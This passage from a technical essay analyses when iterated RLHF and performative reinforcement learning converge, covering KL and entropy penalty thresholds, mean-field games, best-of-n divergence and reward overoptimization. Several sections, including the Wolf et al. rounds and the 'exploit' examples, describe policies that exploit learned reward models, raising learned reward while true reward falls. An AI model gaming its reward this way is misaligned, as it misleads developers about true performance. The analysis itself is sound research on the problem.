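The condition is sufficient for convergence but not necessary, because it multiplies several worst cases that may never occur together. A more direct condition replaces most of them with one number. Let ρ be the largest change in any reward per unit of total variation between the policies that supplied the data. If two policies are a distance T apart, the rewards fitted to their data differ by at most ρT, and the next two policies are at most ρT/(2β) apart. The loop therefore converges if

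β > ρ/2

In the example, the values of L, D, μ and ℓ imply only that ρ is at most 10, so a shift of 0.01 in the policy could change a reward by 0.1. If ρ were actually 0.1, any β above 0.05 would be enough for the loop to converge. Developers could estimate ρ by refitting the reward model on data from two slightly different policies, but this would show the change only on the responses they scored.

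ρ might be small because the reward model may depend little on which policy generated its training data. If people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and the reward model can represent them, the true rewards minimize the loss whichever policy generated the responses. With unlimited data that cover every direction, and no penalty on the parameters, each refit then returns the same reward model, so ρ is zero and the loop settles after one turn at any β. A real loop keeps moving because of errors from preferences that the model can't represent, thin coverage and sampling noise.

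Keeping old data can also help. In a variant of Perdomo and colleagues' one-parameter model, let the outcome be 1 − 1.5θ when the guess is θ, so the sensitivity is 1.5, above the threshold of 1. Retraining on only the latest outcome gives 0, 1, −0.5, 1.75 and −1.63, and the swings keep growing. Retraining on all outcomes so far gives 0, 1, 0.25, 0.375 and 0.39, approaching the stable guess of 0.4. Each new outcome has less weight than the last, so the guesses stop overshooting. Pooling doesn't make the guesses converge when the feedback reinforces itself. If the outcome is 1 + 1.5θ, they still move away from the stable guess, but more slowly.

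### Retraining against an environment that responds

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) studies a loop in which a learner retrains its policy and the environment's rewards and transitions then change in response. The environment takes the place of the refitted reward model. The regularizer acts on the occupancy measure, the expected discounted number of times the policy takes each action in each state. The learner maximizes its total reward minus λ/2 times the sum of the squared occupancies.

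The theorem assumes that when the occupancy measure changes, the rewards change by at most ε_r times as much and the transition probabilities by at most ε_p times as much. With S states, retraining converges to a stable policy if

λ > 12 S^(3/2) (2ε_r + 5Sε_p)/(1 − γ)⁴

For 10 states, γ = 0.9, ε_r = 0.01 and fixed transitions, the threshold is about 76,000. At that strength, the reward has almost no influence. With four actions and rewards between 0 and 1, it could shift the occupancy measure by a distance of less than 0.0001, although the occupancies sum to 10.

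For fixed transitions, however, a short argument gives a threshold more than seven million times lower. Completing the square shows that the best occupancy measure is the feasible one closest to r/λ, where r is the list of rewards. The feasible measures form a fixed convex set, and projecting two points onto such a set never increases the distance between them. A change in the rewards therefore moves the solution by at most 1/λ times as much, and the loop converges whenever λ exceeds ε_r, which is 0.01. The figure of 76,000 comes from the method of proof. Mandal and colleagues had to work through the dual problem because changing transitions also change which occupancy measures are feasible.

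Their bounds on how much return the stable policy loses are just as loose in this example. The first bounds its shortfall from the best possible return in the environment it produces. This bound is a constant times S^(3/2)(ε_r + Sε_p)/(1 − γ)⁶, an expression that equals about 316,000 here, although no policy can earn more than 10. The second compares the stable policy with the performatively optimal one, which earns the most once the environment has responded to it. With four actions, that bound is a constant times about 160,000. Both bounds shrink to zero as the environment becomes less sensitive. With fixed transitions and λ just above 0.01, the first shortfall is actually at most about 0.5, because the penalty cannot exceed that.

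The experiments used a grid on which one agent steers an actor toward a goal and other agents can take a small penalty to override its moves. The other agents choose by a softmax of their action values. Their overrides change where the actor goes, so the transitions are not fixed and the short argument doesn't apply. With λ = 1, retraining failed to converge when the softmax parameter was 200, which makes the softmax very sharp. With the parameter at 10, retraining converged only if λ was large enough, and it converged faster as λ grew. These results agree with the direction of the theorem, but retraining converged with λ far smaller than the theorem's constants require, which include a factor of 1/(1 − γ)⁴, or 10,000 at γ = 0.9.

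Mandal and colleagues also give an example with one state and two actions, a and b, that is small enough to solve with an entropy bonus. Let θ be the probability that the policy chooses a, and let a earn 0.5 − 0.2θ and b earn 0.5 + 0.2θ. Then ρ is 0.2, so a temperature above 0.1 guarantees convergence, although the actual threshold is about 0.068. At a temperature of 0.05, θ eventually alternates between about 0.45 and 0.03.

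Regularization also improves the result in this example. Without it, always choosing b is stable and earns 0.5. At a temperature of 0.1, the loop settles at θ = 0.26 and earns 0.525, which is almost exactly the most any policy can earn.

### Slow environments and poor stable policies

People may adjust to a new policy gradually. Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments*, let the environment depend on its own previous state as well as on the current policy. They compared three schedules:

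- Repeated retraining updates the policy after every round.
- Delayed retraining keeps the same policy for several rounds and then uses only the latest data.
- Mixed delayed retraining also waits, but combines data from all those rounds, with more from the recent ones.

Waiting lets the environment settle before the learner responds to it. In the theorems for known environments, the λ required for delayed retraining includes an extra factor that measures how strongly the environment reacts to the current policy, so a much smaller penalty is enough if that reaction is weak. Mixed delayed retraining has the same requirement on λ but can need fewer samples per round.

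In a version of the grid with λ = 0.1, the mixed schedule settled fastest, even though it retrained the policy only once every three rounds. Rank and colleagues measured each run's distance from the average of its own last ten occupancy measures. This distance shows how quickly a run settled, but not whether it settled on a good policy.

The distinction matters in an experiment from *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025). The environment has five states and four actions, with γ = 0.95 and a temperature of 0.5. The reward for an action equals the probability that the policy chooses it, so a more predictable policy earns more. Retraining started from the uniform policy and never left it. Under that policy, all four actions earn 0.25 and lead to the same distribution of next states, so the entropy bonus makes an even split optimal.

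The uniform policy earns a discounted return of 5, whereas always choosing the same action would earn 20. Even with the entropy bonus, the uniform policy's total is only 18.9. Chen and Huang propose an algorithm that estimates how the return changes once the environment has responded, and it found better policies from the same starting point.

Whether the loop ends at the uniform policy depends on the temperature as well as the starting point. If the policy starts out slightly favouring the same action in every state, exact retraining at a temperature of 0.5 halves that preference each round. At a temperature of 0.2, the preference instead grows by about 25% per round at first, and the policy ends up choosing that action with probability 0.98. The uniform policy is stable at every temperature, meaning that retraining leaves it unchanged. Any temperature high enough to guarantee a single stable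 policy therefore guarantees that the loop ends at this poor one.

### The same threshold in games

A similar problem arises in mean-field games, where a very large number of identical players each respond to the distribution of everyone's states. Cui and Koeppl (2021), in *Approximately Solving Mean Field Games via Entropy-Regularized Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied the simplest way to look for an equilibrium, which is to compute the best policy against the current population, let everyone adopt it, and repeat. They proved that if the best policy always comes from a finite set, such as the deterministic policies, the map from one population to the next is either constant or not Lipschitz, again because the best policy jumps at a tie.

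In their example, players choose left or right and pay a penalty equal to the share of players who made the same choice. If 60% go left, right is better, so everyone goes right, then everyone goes left, and the population keeps alternating. With an entropy bonus of temperature α, each round multiplies a small deviation from an even split by −1/(2α), so the population settles at an even split if α exceeds 0.5 and alternates if α is lower. At α = 0.4, the share going left eventually alternates between 0.86 and 0.14. The rewards change by exactly as much as the population does, so ρ is 1 and the condition α > ρ/2 gives the exact threshold.

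For general games, Cui and Koeppl prove convergence if the temperature exceeds

½ |A|(|A| − 1) K_Q K_Ψ (q_max/q_min)²

Here |A| is the number of actions, K_Q is the rate at which action values change with the population, and K_Ψ is the rate at which the population changes with the policy. q_max and q_min are the reference policy's largest and smallest action probabilities. In the left-right game, the formula gives 1, twice the exact threshold. For a choice among 50,000 tokens, the first factor alone would be over a billion.

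The covariance bound removes this dependence. If the action values change by at most K_Q times the change in the population, each choice moves by at most K_Q/(2α) times that change. The loop then converges if α exceeds K_Q K_Ψ/2, which in the left-right game gives the exact threshold of 0.5.

High temperatures have a drawback here too, because the players settle on an equilibrium of the regularized game, which only approximates the original one. Cui and Koeppl found that they could often choose a temperature low enough for a good approximation but high enough for the iteration to converge. *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (Akbaş, Saldı and colleagues, 2026) reviews later convergence results and finds that they also require strong regularization relative to how sensitive the game is. In games with a fixed number of steps, the available convergence condition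 requires stronger regularization as the number of steps increases.

Akbaş and colleagues' own theorem concerns long-run average rewards and needs a second condition that no choice of temperature can guarantee. At every step, there must be some minimum probability that the next state comes from a fixed distribution, regardless of the current state and action. This makes the influence of past states fade. The minimum probability must exceed the rate at which the population directly alters the transitions. Otherwise the population could keep shifting even if nobody changed policy. Judges whose standards drift with the answers they have recently read could create similar feedback in RLHF, and a KL penalty on the policy would not remove it.

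Logit equilibria extend the idea to games with a few players. Each player chooses actions with probabilities given by a softmax of their expected payoffs, which depend on the other players' probabilities. Let R be the difference between a player's highest and lowest payoffs. With two players, if one player's probabilities change by T in total variation, the other's expected payoffs change by at most RT, so the other's next response changes by at most RT/(2α). Repeated responses therefore converge if α exceeds R/2. With N players, the same argument gives a threshold of (N − 1)R/2.

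Matching pennies shows that the two-player threshold can be exact. One player wins 1 if two coins match and loses 1 if they don't, and the other player has the opposite payoffs, so R is 2. If both players respond simultaneously, each round multiplies their distance from an even split by about 1/α. Their policies therefore spiral toward the even split if α is above 1 and away from it if α is below 1.

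A temperature of R/2 is high, but players still respond to incentives. In a choice between two actions, an action whose payoff is higher by the full range R gets a probability of 0.88. The example threshold for RLHF, a β of 5 for rewards between 0 and 1, is ten times as high relative to the range of rewards. In a game, a change in another player's policy can alter payoffs only in proportion to their range, but refitting a reward model can amplify a small change in the data when μ is small.

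### Four rounds of iterated RLHF

Wolf and colleagues' experiment was far below the threshold, but its loop still produced better policies over four rounds. With their sensitivity constant of 5,000, L = D = 1 and ℓ/μ = 10, the bound allows each turn of the loop to multiply the distance between two reward models by up to 50,000. In the first round, the judge's scores fell below zero once the policy was more than about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth, the scores stayed positive even at high divergences for every method of combining the preference data that the experiment compared.

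Each round collected comparisons for 1,000 prompts, followed by 6,000 steps of PPO. Most configurations used eight random seeds. Training the reward model on the pooled data from all rounds worked best, particularly at divergences between 50 and 200 nats. Averaging the reward models' scores or weights gave no clear advantage over using only the latest model, although averaging scores worked better with larger reward models.

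The choice of starting policy also mattered a great deal. Wolf and colleagues compared three options:

| Starting policy for each round | Result |
|---|---|
| The original fine-tuned policy | Most robust, with the least exploitation of the reward model |
| The last round's policy | Exploited the reward model again in round two and did not recover; average judge's score no higher than zero in rounds three and four |
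| A mixture of the last round's starting and final weights | Improved steadily, but did not rescue the worst seeds or fully catch up with restarts |

The closed form suggests why continuing from the last policy did so badly. The KL penalty in those runs pulled toward the policy that started the round, so the rewards added up across rounds, as they do with reference resets. Suppose the first reward model wrongly scores an exploit 0.5 above good answers, and every later model correctly scores it 0.1 below them. After a restart, the exploit disappears at once. With continuation, its combined lead is still 0.4 after the second round and takes five correct rounds to reach zero. Real training stops short of these optima, but it is also slow to leave a response on which the policy has converged. Wolf and colleagues likewise attribute the failure to falling entropy.

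The success of restarts is evidence that a loop can be useful without meeting the condition. It is weaker evidence that the loop converges, because scores alone cannot establish that. Wolf and colleagues compared the distribution of the learned rewards with that of the judge's scores, and in every round the gap grew again at high divergences. Even a perfect match would not have shown that the reward model had stopped changing, because two models can produce the same distribution of scores while scoring individual responses differently. Wolf and colleagues also standardized the scores before comparing them, which hides changes in scale that alter the effective strength of the penalty.

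Several factors besides regularization may have contributed to the improvement. The judge was a fixed model with consistent preferences, so more comparisons could help the reward model match those preferences more closely. By the fourth round, the pooled dataset was four times its original size, and only a quarter of it came from the newest policy. The amount of data can't be the whole explanation, because training on only the latest comparisons also improved on the first round. Those comparisons came from the policy's recent answers, where the previous reward model's errors were most likely to appear.

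The KL penalty itself probably contributed little. With β = 0.0001, a policy 200 nats from its reference lost only 0.02 in reward. If the loop is a contraction, two copies that start with different reward models should move closer together. Running such pairs at several values of β would show how much the penalty contributes.

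## What the guarantee costs in optimization power

In the worked example for RLHF, the loop was certain to converge only if β exceeded 5. At β = 5, with rewards between 0 and 1, the optimal policy's expected reward is at most 0.05 higher than the reference policy's. The fifth premise requires that enough optimization power remain to justify the training. Optimization power means the gain in expected reward over the reference policy, reported with the KL divergence from that policy needed to achieve it.

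### Reward gained and KL spent

Write η for 1/β, so that η = 0 gives the reference policy and a larger η means a weaker penalty. The optimal policy is then proportional to π_ref(y) exp(η r(y)). Raising η adds a multiple of the reward to itself, so the covariance formula applies with the reward in both places:

d/dη E_η(r) = Var_η(r)

The expected reward therefore rises at a rate equal to its variance under the current policy. The KL divergence from the reference is η E_η(r) − ln Z, and the derivative of ln Z is E_η(r), so the divergence rises at the rate η Var_η(r). Adding up both rates from η = 0 to η = 1/β gives

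gain = ∫ Var_η(r) dη and KL = ∫ η Var_η(r) dη

*BRAT* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves both identities and checks them numerically on answers sampled from two 8-billion-parameter models. The integrals matched the exact values to about one part in a million. An approximation that holds the variance at its starting value was already far off at β = 0.5.

The variance of a reward with range R is at most R²/4. Hence

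gain ≤ R²/(4β) and KL ≤ R²/(8β²)

At β = 5 and R = 1, the upper limits are 0.05 for the reward gain and 0.005 nats for the KL divergence. Two equally likely responses with rewards of 1 and 0 come very close to both. The gain also has a lower limit, because *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) shows that the variance cannot fall faster than exp(−Rη). For the same two responses, the gain must be at least 0.045.

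If all of the reference policy's responses earn the same reward, the variance is zero and optimization gains nothing at any β. Zhou and colleagues sampled 48 answers to each of 128 grade-school math problems, and the rewards varied on only 22 of the problems.

The next table assumes answers earn 1 if right and 0 if wrong. It applies the more direct convergence condition, β > ρ/2, where ρ measures how much refitted rewards change when the policy changes.

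| β | Sensitivity constant | Convergence guaranteed if ρ is below | Success rate, starting at 50% | Starting at 10% | Starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 10 | 55% | 12% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 73% | 23% | 2.7% |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 | 98% | 86% | 36% |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.2 | 99.995% | 99.96% | 99.6% |

Whether the fourth and fifth premises can both hold therefore depends on ρ. If ρ were 10, the guarantee would leave training almost pointless, but if it were 0.1, a β of 0.1 would guarantee convergence and still let the policy earn nearly all the available reward.

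No other regularizer avoids this loss of optimization power. The loss applies to any training method that has a sensitivity constant C and returns the reference policy when all rewards are equal.

1. A reward with range R differs from a constant reward, set at the middle of the range, by at most R/2.
2. The trained policy is therefore within CR/2 of the reference in total variation.
3. Moving that much probability changes the average reward by at most R times as much, so the gain is at most CR²/2.

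With C = 0.1 and R = 1, the limit is again 0.05. A policy that hardly reacts to any change in reward cannot react much to the reward itself.

### Best-of-n sampling as a yardstick

Best-of-n sampling is a simple alternative to reinforcement learning. It draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. The usual formula for its KL divergence from the reference is

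KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16, this gives a KL of 1.84 nats. By the earlier limit on KL, a KL-regularized optimum can reach that value only if its sensitivity constant is at least √(2 × KL)/R. With R = 1, matching the KL of best-of-16 requires a constant of at least 1.9, or a β of at most 0.26. Even matching best-of-2, at 0.19 nats, requires a β of at most 0.80.

These minimum constants are optimistic. If rewards under the reference policy are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, best-of-16 raises the average reward from 0.5 to 0.94. The KL-regularized optimum with the same KL divergence from the reference has almost exactly the same average reward, but its β is 0.059 and its constant is 8.5. At β = 5, the gain is 0.017, a tenth of the gain from best-of-2.

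*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula gives only an upper limit on the true divergence. With two equally likely responses, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when the same response is unlikely to turn up twice among the n samples. If no response has a probability above one in a million, the error for best-of-16 is less than 0.0005 nats. The formula therefore suits long texts whose rewards all differ, but not short answers or right-or-wrong scoring.

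A smaller true divergence does not always mean that a smaller constant would be enough. In the two-response case, best-of-16 picks the better response with odds of 65,535 to 1, and a KL-regularized optimum with the same odds has a constant of 5.5.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) shows that no policy, however developers obtain it, can gain more than √(2σ² × KL) in average reward over the reference policy. σ bounds the spread of rewards under the reference policy and is at most R/2 for rewards with range R. A policy 0.005 nats from the reference can therefore gain at most 0.05 when R = 1.

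### A decided policy barely reacts

Defenders of weak penalties can fairly reply that the sensitivity constant is a worst case, which a policy reaches only when it is evenly split. With two responses, A and B, the probability p of A changes at a rate of p(1 − p)/β as A's reward lead over B changes, and this rate can be tiny once p is close to 1.

| β | Probability of A when it leads by 1 | Rate of change at that lead | Rate of change at a tie |
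|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.0005 | 2.5 |

At a lead of 1, the policy with β = 0.1 is about 400 times less sensitive than the one with β = 1. At any lead g, the sensitivity never exceeds 0.224/g, however weak the penalty. If developers could count on the best response keeping a large lead, they could use a weak penalty, gain nearly all the reward and still have a policy that responds smoothly.

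Refitting the reward model changes A's lead. If A leads because the reward model overrates it, the policy produces A repeatedly, people mark it down, and the next reward model lowers its score. At β = 0.1, the first corrections do almost nothing. Reducing the lead from 1 to 0.5 lowers A's probability by only 0.007, but going from a lead of 0.2 to a deficit of 0.2 lowers it by 0.76.

Crossing a tie once causes a single jump, after which the loop can still settle. What matters is where the corrections stop. Let A's true lead be g₀, and let the refitted reward model overrate whichever response is scarcer in the latest data, so that the learned lead is g₀ + 0.5(1 − 2p). Here ρ is 0.5, so the loop is certain to converge if β is above 0.25. At β = 0.1, if the policy starts slightly off an even split, the outcome depends on the true lead:

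| True lead of A | Long-run behaviour of A's probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | Settles at 0.994 |
| 0.3 | Alternates between 0.12 and 0.999 |
| 0 | Alternates between 0.007 and 0.993 |

The policy can settle only if the true lead exceeds about 0.59. The defenders are right when the best response's true lead is larger than the amount refitting can remove plus a margin that depends on β. A true deficit of the same size is equally safe, because the policy then settles on B. The worst case is the right guide when the true difference is small, because the feedback then keeps the learned rewards nearly tied, where the policy is most sensitive.

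Small reward differences are likely in open-ended writing, where many answers are about equally good. They also arise by chance when there are many candidates. Among a million independent, normally distributed rewards, the top two differ by only about 0.2 standard deviations on average. After a refit removes one exploit, the next most overrated response may score only slightly lower. A mathematics problem with one correct answer is safer if we group responses by their final answer, although the policy can still move between different ways of writing the same solution.

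### More learned reward can mean less true reward

The gains described so far are in the learned reward, but developers want true reward, and a weaker penalty does not always increase it. As the penalty weakens, average true reward changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the learned reward under the current policy. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) uses this identity to state that once the covariance turns negative, the true reward falls while the learned reward keeps rising.

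For example, suppose the reference policy assigns probability 0.899 to ordinary answers, 0.1 to good answers and 0.001 to an exploit. Their learned rewards are 0, 1 and 1.5, and their true rewards are 0, 1 and 0.

| β | Sensitivity constant | KL spent (nats) | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
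| 0.1 | 5 | 4.4 | 1.30 | 0.40 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 6.9 | 1.50 | 0.005 |

The best penalty here is 0.2. Lowering the penalty from 5 to 0.2 greatly increases true reward, but lowering it further loses nearly all of that gain. Below 0.2, a smoother policy also earns more true reward, so the guarantee doesn't reduce it.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall in language models. A fixed 6-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human judgement and labelled 100,000 comparisons, on which they trained smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against the smaller models and scored the results with the large one. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the true score followed

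- d(a − b d) for best-of-n sampling
- d(a − b ln d) for reinforcement learning

where a and b are fitted constants that differ between the two methods. Larger reward models had smaller values of b, so the score fell more slowly. The best-of-n curve passed a real test of prediction. Gao and colleagues chose its form using data up to about 6 nats, and it then predicted the scores up to about 10 nats. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model.

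Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the learned reward but did not measurably raise the true score. It acted like early stopping, so they set it to zero in their other experiments, though they warned that this result could be sensitive to the training settings. The finding can be a reason to drop the penalty, but it can equally be a reason to keep it. If true reward depends only on the divergence reached, a penalty sacrifices no true reward compared with stopping early at the same divergence, and it adds a sensitivity constant that holds for any length of training.

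Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same progress. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can also drift in ways unrelated to reward, which adds KL without any gain. Recent measurements by Zhou and colleagues suggest one source of the extra KL. They computed an update from 16 sampled responses to each of 128 mathematics problems, then tested it on 48 other responses to the same problems. They measured the cosine similarity between the actual change in log-probability and the change implied by the reward. The similarity on the new responses was only about 11% as high as on the original 16, though still well above chance.

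For small updates, the KL needed for a given gain is proportional to 1/c², where c is this cosine similarity. An update with c = 0.1 therefore needs 100 times as much KL as a perfectly aligned one. The limits above describe the exact optimum, so real training needs more KL to reach the same reward.

Gao and colleagues also used their formula to predict the benefit of refitting. If a and b stay the same and the distances covered in each round add up to d, splitting the training into k rounds raises the final true score by b d ln k. Adding a second round raises the score by 0.69bd, while adding a fourth raises it by only 0.29bd. Wolf and colleagues saw gains shrink after the third round. However, their most successful policies restarted from the same point each round, so the distances did not add up and the results match the prediction only roughly.

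### How much optimization the data can support

The 2022 study did not find a clear rule for how the best KL divergence depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, each response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ, and the developers have M comparisons. They prove that a policy within K nats of the reference gains at most

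σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2qM)})

where q is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The first term in the minimum limits how far the policy can move, and the second limits how much the comparisons can reveal. Once K exceeds the second term, spending more KL cannot raise the limit on true reward.

This gives an estimate of the weakest penalty worth using. With 300,000 comparisons and the most generous value, q = 1, the data support at most 13.3 nats. For normally distributed rewards, the exact optimum has a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²) nats from the reference policy, which reaches 13.3 at β = 0.19σ. With σ = 1, the sensitivity constant is then 2.6. A thousand times as much data would raise it only to 3.2. Common penalties give constants of several hundred or more, but in this model the extra sensitivity has no benefit.

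The estimate depends on the model's strong assumption that a comparison provides no information about responses outside it. Real reward models generalize to new responses, which is why developers train them. To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. They then applied best-of-n sampling, or the closed-form KL-regularized policy, to 8,192 responses for each of 128 new prompts.

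The highest true reward grew roughly in proportion to √(ln M), a form that explained 95% to 99% of the variation. For the smallest reward model, ln M fitted about equally well, and growth is slow under either form. But the experiment reweighted responses from the reference policy instead of training a new one, so the results do not include the inefficiency of reinforcement learning.

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a policy tied to a fixed reference can come within ε of the best possible reward only if β is of order ε. For example, with two responses and an even reference, the policy's average reward falls short of the best by up to 0.28β, and the shortfall is greatest when the better response leads by 1.28β. Keeping the shortfall below 0.01 at every lead requires a β below 0.036, which means a constant of at least 14.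 If the lead is known to be 1, a β of 0.2 is enough and the constant is 2.5. The very weak penalty is therefore needed to choose almost perfectly between responses with nearly equal rewards.

Training with a weak penalty may also fail to reach the better optimum that the penalty allows. Huang, Jiang and colleagues construct a problem in which the reference gives the best response a probability of at least one in six. Plain gradient training first drives that probability almost to zero, even as average reward rises, and then needs exponentially many steps to recover. A penalty weak enough to permit a near-optimal policy starts to pull the policy back toward the reference only after this collapse. Huang, Jiang and colleagues recommend combining stronger penalties with reference resets, which recover the lost reward but, as shown earlier, let the constant grow with each round on the same reward.

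### Penalties in published training runs

The table lists penalties for departing from a reference policy in training runs published in 2025 and 2026. The last column gives 1/(2β), the constant that the exact optimum would have if the developers had used unmodified rewards.

| Training run | Reward | β | 1/(2β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ackermann and colleagues, version without resets | Learned | 0.06 | 8.3 |
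| *DeepSeek-R1*, R1-Zero model | Rules for accuracy and format | 0.001 | 500 |
| Xu | Separate reward models for three classes of prompt | 0.001 | 500 |
| Wolf and colleagues | Learned | 0.0001 | 5,000 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 1 if correct, 0 if not | No penalty | None |

Smaller academic runs use KL coefficients in the same range. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) used 0.001 for grade-school mathematics, *Through the Valley* (2025) used 0.0001 with rewards of 0 and 1, and *DeepTool* (2026) used zero. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* also used 0.0001. Ackermann and colleagues list GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 among the models trained without a KL penalty.

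*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that when the KL coefficient is zero, the objective no longer refers to the original model. If answers are either right or wrong, every policy that always answers correctly is then equally optimal.

For several of these runs, 1/(2β) is an underestimate. R1-Zero's developers and Xu both divided rewards by the group's standard deviation, so no single constant applies. Clipping did little to compensate for this at DeepSeek. In the first reinforcement-learning stage of the later R1 model, DeepSeek set the clip width to 10, so the clip acted only on tokens that had become more than 11 times as likely. The developers reported that a narrower clip cut off the gradients of many tokens and made the model worse, while a wider one could make training unstable.

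Some runs need a penalty for another reason, to make reusing a batch safer. In small experiments with a reward only at the end of each task, *Target Policy Optimization* found that GRPO's error rose during training unless a penalty of 0.04 held the policy near the one that had generated the data. Because this penalty's reference moves with the policy, it does not provide a lasting sensitivity constant.

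At β = 0.001, the convergence condition requires ρ to be below 0.002. This means that replacing all the data from one policy with data from a completely different one could not change any reward by more than 0.002. At β = 0.0001, the limit is 0.0002. Probably no learned reward model is that stable, so penalties this small give a refitting loop no useful guarantee.

This is not a problem for most of the runs, because their rewards came from fixed rules that nobody refits. It matters more for learned rewards, which R1 used in the last 400 steps of its second stage. That stage kept most of the first stage's settings. DeepSeek trained the helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers. In Aouad and colleagues' model, that many comparisons support at most 11.8 nats, or a constant of 2.4 if rewards have a standard deviation of 1.

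For right-or-wrong answers, the exact optimum at β = 0.1 already captures nearly all the reward. Developers still choose weaker penalties, and inefficient training is a likely reason. Wolf and colleagues' policies diverged by more than 200 nats, whereas best-of-1,000 sampling diverges by about 6. At β = 0.1, the penalty for 200 nats would be 20 units of reward, far more than the maximum score of 1. If training reached the same reward with less divergence, developers could use a much stronger penalty.
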